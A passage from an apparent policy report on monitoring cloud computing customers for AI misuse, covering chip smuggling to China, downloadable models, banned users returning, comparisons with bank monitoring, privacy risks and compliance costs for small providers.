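| Rented by Chinese companies | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The upper limit for Chinese rentals is all the computing power on the market, so it is not very informative. The lower figure comes from journalists' reports and company announcements. If it is about right, Chinese companies rent around 7 percent of the computing power available and have obtained about as much from smugglers as from the cloud.

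### Doing without a provider

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own machine has no account for anyone to monitor. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of about four months since January 2026. With that gap, a dangerous ability that first appeared in a hosted model in January would be available for download in May, and closing a user's account would no longer cut off their access to it. The gap could be longer or shorter for a particular ability because the estimate comes from an index that combines many tests.

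Users of downloadable models can narrow the gap with hosted models by using more computing power on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite a small downloadable model from the Qwen3 family that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, in this way. They expect some malicious users to turn to downloadable models to avoid having to get around a hosted model's safeguards. Some attackers already use such models, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's November warning. A user may still need to rent a server to run the largest of these models, but an order for one server is not unusual.

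Smuggled chips are an alternative for larger jobs. If someone gathered all 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, they could do more than a dozen frontier training runs at once. But many of the chips reached China through dealers who sold a few hundred at a time, although US prosecutors have also accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The total is uncertain because Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its median guess, about a quarter, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds a clue from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

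The remote access rule covers foreign data centers that use American chips, so a provider outside its reach would need non-American chips, which are scarce. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export. This scarcity makes dangerous users more dependent on American chips for now, but that could change within a few years.

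Monitoring also works only if the provider wants to catch customers who misuse its services. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. No court has established where the other 50,000 went. If a cloud company did send chips to China, its customer records would be useless as a safeguard, even if they looked complete.

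### Traces and reviews

A change in how much computing an account uses leaves a clear trace, because the provider bills for it. A change in ownership is harder to trace because it often appears only in other people's records, and a change in purpose is harder still. Goemans and colleagues raise a further doubt about hosted models and small rentals. Someone searching for software flaws might use an unusual amount of computing power, but as heavy use becomes normal, that use may no longer stand out to a cloud provider.

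Whether reviews catch malicious use depends on the rule that triggers them, since a rule strict enough to avoid most false alarms also misses many malicious accounts. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, so that a content classifier's warning and a jump in computing use could together justify reading selected logs, unless the activity fitted a verified user's known work. They also say that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud-level monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

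### Where banned users go

Many banned users come back. Anthropic said of the resellers behind the copying campaigns, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place" (The Hacker News, 2026). One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so losing a few hundred would hardly have interrupted it. The biology platform that Anthropic shut down in May was also back within days.

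Others use several companies' models from the start. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's next report under the same title (2026) notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work. If OpenAI bans a group like this, the group loses access to one of its tools and is perhaps delayed by a few days.

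These cases show that displacement happens, but not how common it is. A company can report only the returning users it recognizes. If it sees no further sign of a banned user, it can't tell whether that person gave up, moved to a competitor or came back undetected.

For users who do return, the effect of monitoring depends on how fast the provider finds them and how long they need to start again. Suppose a provider takes 30 days to notice a malicious account, and the user needs three days to get another. The user is active for 30 days out of every 33, or 91 percent of the time. If the provider finds each new account in three days, this falls to 50 percent. Now suppose the user needs 5,000 connected chips and takes 90 days to arrange another contract. Even if the provider takes 30 days to detect this user, they will be active only 25 percent of the time.

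Large renters are slower to replace a provider because they have to find another with enough free chips, negotiate and pay. Tan reports that much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, so a latecomer may find little left. A customer that has backup contracts or has split its work between providers from the start would lose much less time.

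Malicious users who move elsewhere after losing an account often end up with a worse option. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Tests of shadow APIs found that a user who turns to an illegal reseller may pay for a leading model and receive a weaker one. Account closures can therefore make misuse more expensive and less effective even when they don't end it.

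Displacement can also be useful to the US government. Before the remote access rule existed, Tan warned that restricting only data centers abroad would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States instead. Tan thinks they have mostly avoided doing so because American agencies have more power to collect intelligence at home. If the new rule pushes some of these companies to American data centers, they will keep their access to American chips, but the US government will be able to observe them more easily.

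### What banking can show

Banks have monitored accounts for decades, but their experience shows the drawbacks of monitoring much more clearly than whether it prevents crime. Compliance costs tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, most alerts lead to no report, and many banks near the Mexican border have closed customers' accounts over concerns about the rules.

None of this shows how much laundering the rules prevented. That would require comparing the amount of money laundered with the amount criminals would have laundered without the rules, and both are hidden. The number of reports is a poor substitute, since a bank that fears a fine can file more of them without stopping any crime.

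Banking would be an imperfect guide even with better figures. A drug dealer who wants to buy a house with cash will usually need a bank at some point, and so will the seller. Other banks have the same legal duties, and a transfer between two banks gives both a chance to notice suspicious activity. But computing doesn't have to go through any particular company. A user can run a job on their own server, and no second provider has to accept the result.

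Bank customers and cloud customers also lose different things when their accounts are closed. If a bank freezes the dealer's million dollars, the dealer may never get it back. If a cloud provider stops a training run after 40 days, the customer loses access to the chips but may have a copy of the model from the night before on its own disk, and can resume training from that copy once it finds other chips.

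The comparison works best for frontier training, where a customer needs thousands of chips for weeks and a few companies own most of those chips, and worst for the hackers the 2021 order targeted. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded in September 2023 that verifying foreign cloud customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by such hackers. But the committee was judging identity checks, not monitoring of what customers do afterwards. The Coalition prefers actively detecting and preventing attacks to collecting personal information, which is partly an argument for watching accounts more closely.

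### Delay, evidence and early warning

Monitoring can be worthwhile even if it only delays malicious use. If downloadable models are four months behind the best hosted model, keeping a dangerous user off the hosted model gives software companies four months to fix the flaws it can find. The delay would be much less useful if companies didn't fix those flaws in that time.

Records can also help investigators after an attack. The provider's log-in and payment records would survive even if the attacker wiped the rented server, and might connect one attack with another. But if the attacker used a false name and a prepaid card, the records would still give investigators little useful information.

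Early warning is perhaps the best-supported benefit. Anthropic found MiniMax's copying campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The warning didn't prevent the launch, but it let Anthropic observe the whole process, from collecting answers to launching the product, and learn how such campaigns work. The attack software behind this fall's hacking is also easy to detect for now, according to the National Cyber Security Centre. Martin reports that the Centre calls the software's activity noisy, but warns that later versions may be stealthier.

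Early warning can conflict with prevention. American law lets the government collect intelligence from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suggests that Chinese developers who rent American chips may reveal how advanced they are. If the government drives them away, it would lose that intelligence. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how valuable it is, so Tan doesn't reach a conclusion and asks Congress to evaluate the tradeoff before cutting off access.

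Ordinary good security protects against hacking wherever the attacker's computing comes from. The National Cyber Security Centre says such security would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. A hospital that updates its software and removes forgotten access keys is protected against an attacker with a stolen account, and also against one with a downloaded model, whom account monitoring can't stop.

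### Privacy and the risk of stolen records

A company's training plans can be among its most valuable secrets. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plan for reporting training runs threatened privacy and trade secrets. They also feared that it could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere. Mistral, a French AI company with good access to Macron, may have influenced some of these objections, but a company with nothing to hide could still object to a foreign government knowing when its next model will be finished.

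Officials can reply that only a handful of foreign companies have the money to train such models, and that most of those in allied countries had already agreed to share details voluntarily. This is a good answer to objections about training reports, but not about identity checks, which the 2024 proposal would require for every foreign customer, however small. Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. A cloud company would then only need to confirm that its customer had filed a report.

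If providers demand documents from everyone, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicts, Americans will lose privacy too. The Coalition adds that some people would give up services that protect them online, such as proxies, rather than hand over identification.

The identity records that providers collected would attract thieves. With a stolen passport scan and a list of a company's owners, a criminal could impersonate that company when opening an account with another provider, so a leak at one provider would weaken the checks at others. Providers can reduce the risk by recording that they examined a passport instead of keeping a copy, and by deleting records they no longer need. But an auditor will ask for evidence that the check was done properly, and the 2024 proposal's retention rule would limit what providers could delete.

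### Small providers and foreign customers

The Department of Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Coalition contrasts this with the 2022 survey of global banks, in which each review cost $500 to $4,500. A provider with 500 customers would pay $19,500 at the Department's estimate and as much as $2.25 million at the banks' costs.

Neither figure is right for every account, since a bank's review of a company with subsidiaries in six countries has little in common with a form for someone renting one server. Under the model procedure, the small provider with 500 customers had 30 in the two higher tiers. If each of those cost $4,500 and the rest cost $39 each, the total would be about $153,000. That would be a minor expense for a large provider, but it could equal the salary of the only person who handles security at a small firm. Strict identity rules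 could therefore push customers toward the few companies that already own most of the chips.

Foreign customers could also leave American providers, or choose data centers that don't use American chips. Tan expects some foreign data centers to consider Chinese chips if vetting becomes expensive enough, and notes that the market for leased data center space in Southeast Asia should grow 42 percent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. Switching to Chinese chips is hard today because they are in short supply, but a government that imposes costs on these data centers now risks pushing them to switch if they have a good alternative when they replace their equipment.

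### Monitoring compared with refusing whole countries

Supporters of monitoring often compare it with export controls rather than with having no controls. When a government blocks chip exports to a country, universities and hospitals there lose access along with any attackers. Heim and Egan note that a cloud provider can monitor and limit computing power for each customer. It could rent 5,000 chips to a Malaysian bank, refuse a military laboratory, and limit a start-up to 100 chips while seeking more information.

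This precision depends on knowing who the customers are. Tan describes a trade-off in drafting such rules. If the rules restrict only Chinese renters, providers have to detect shell companies, disguised locations and work spread over several data centers. Restricting all foreigners avoids that problem but loses the precision, along with a good deal of revenue and goodwill.

The US government has been unwilling to rely on monitoring alone. The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, which Morrison Foerster attributes to the risk of diversion. That worry is reasonable, because a provider's customer records can't prevent someone from physically taking its chips. But the requirement means a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now needs a license too, unless it has an American parent.

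The customer test is also broader than some supporters of cloud controls wanted. Tan proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security start with companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, and examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier models. Training a frontier model in two months would take a cluster of about 48,000 H100s, while the remote access rule applies from about 758. This low threshold makes it harder for a large customer to hide among small ones, but it also covers many companies that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.
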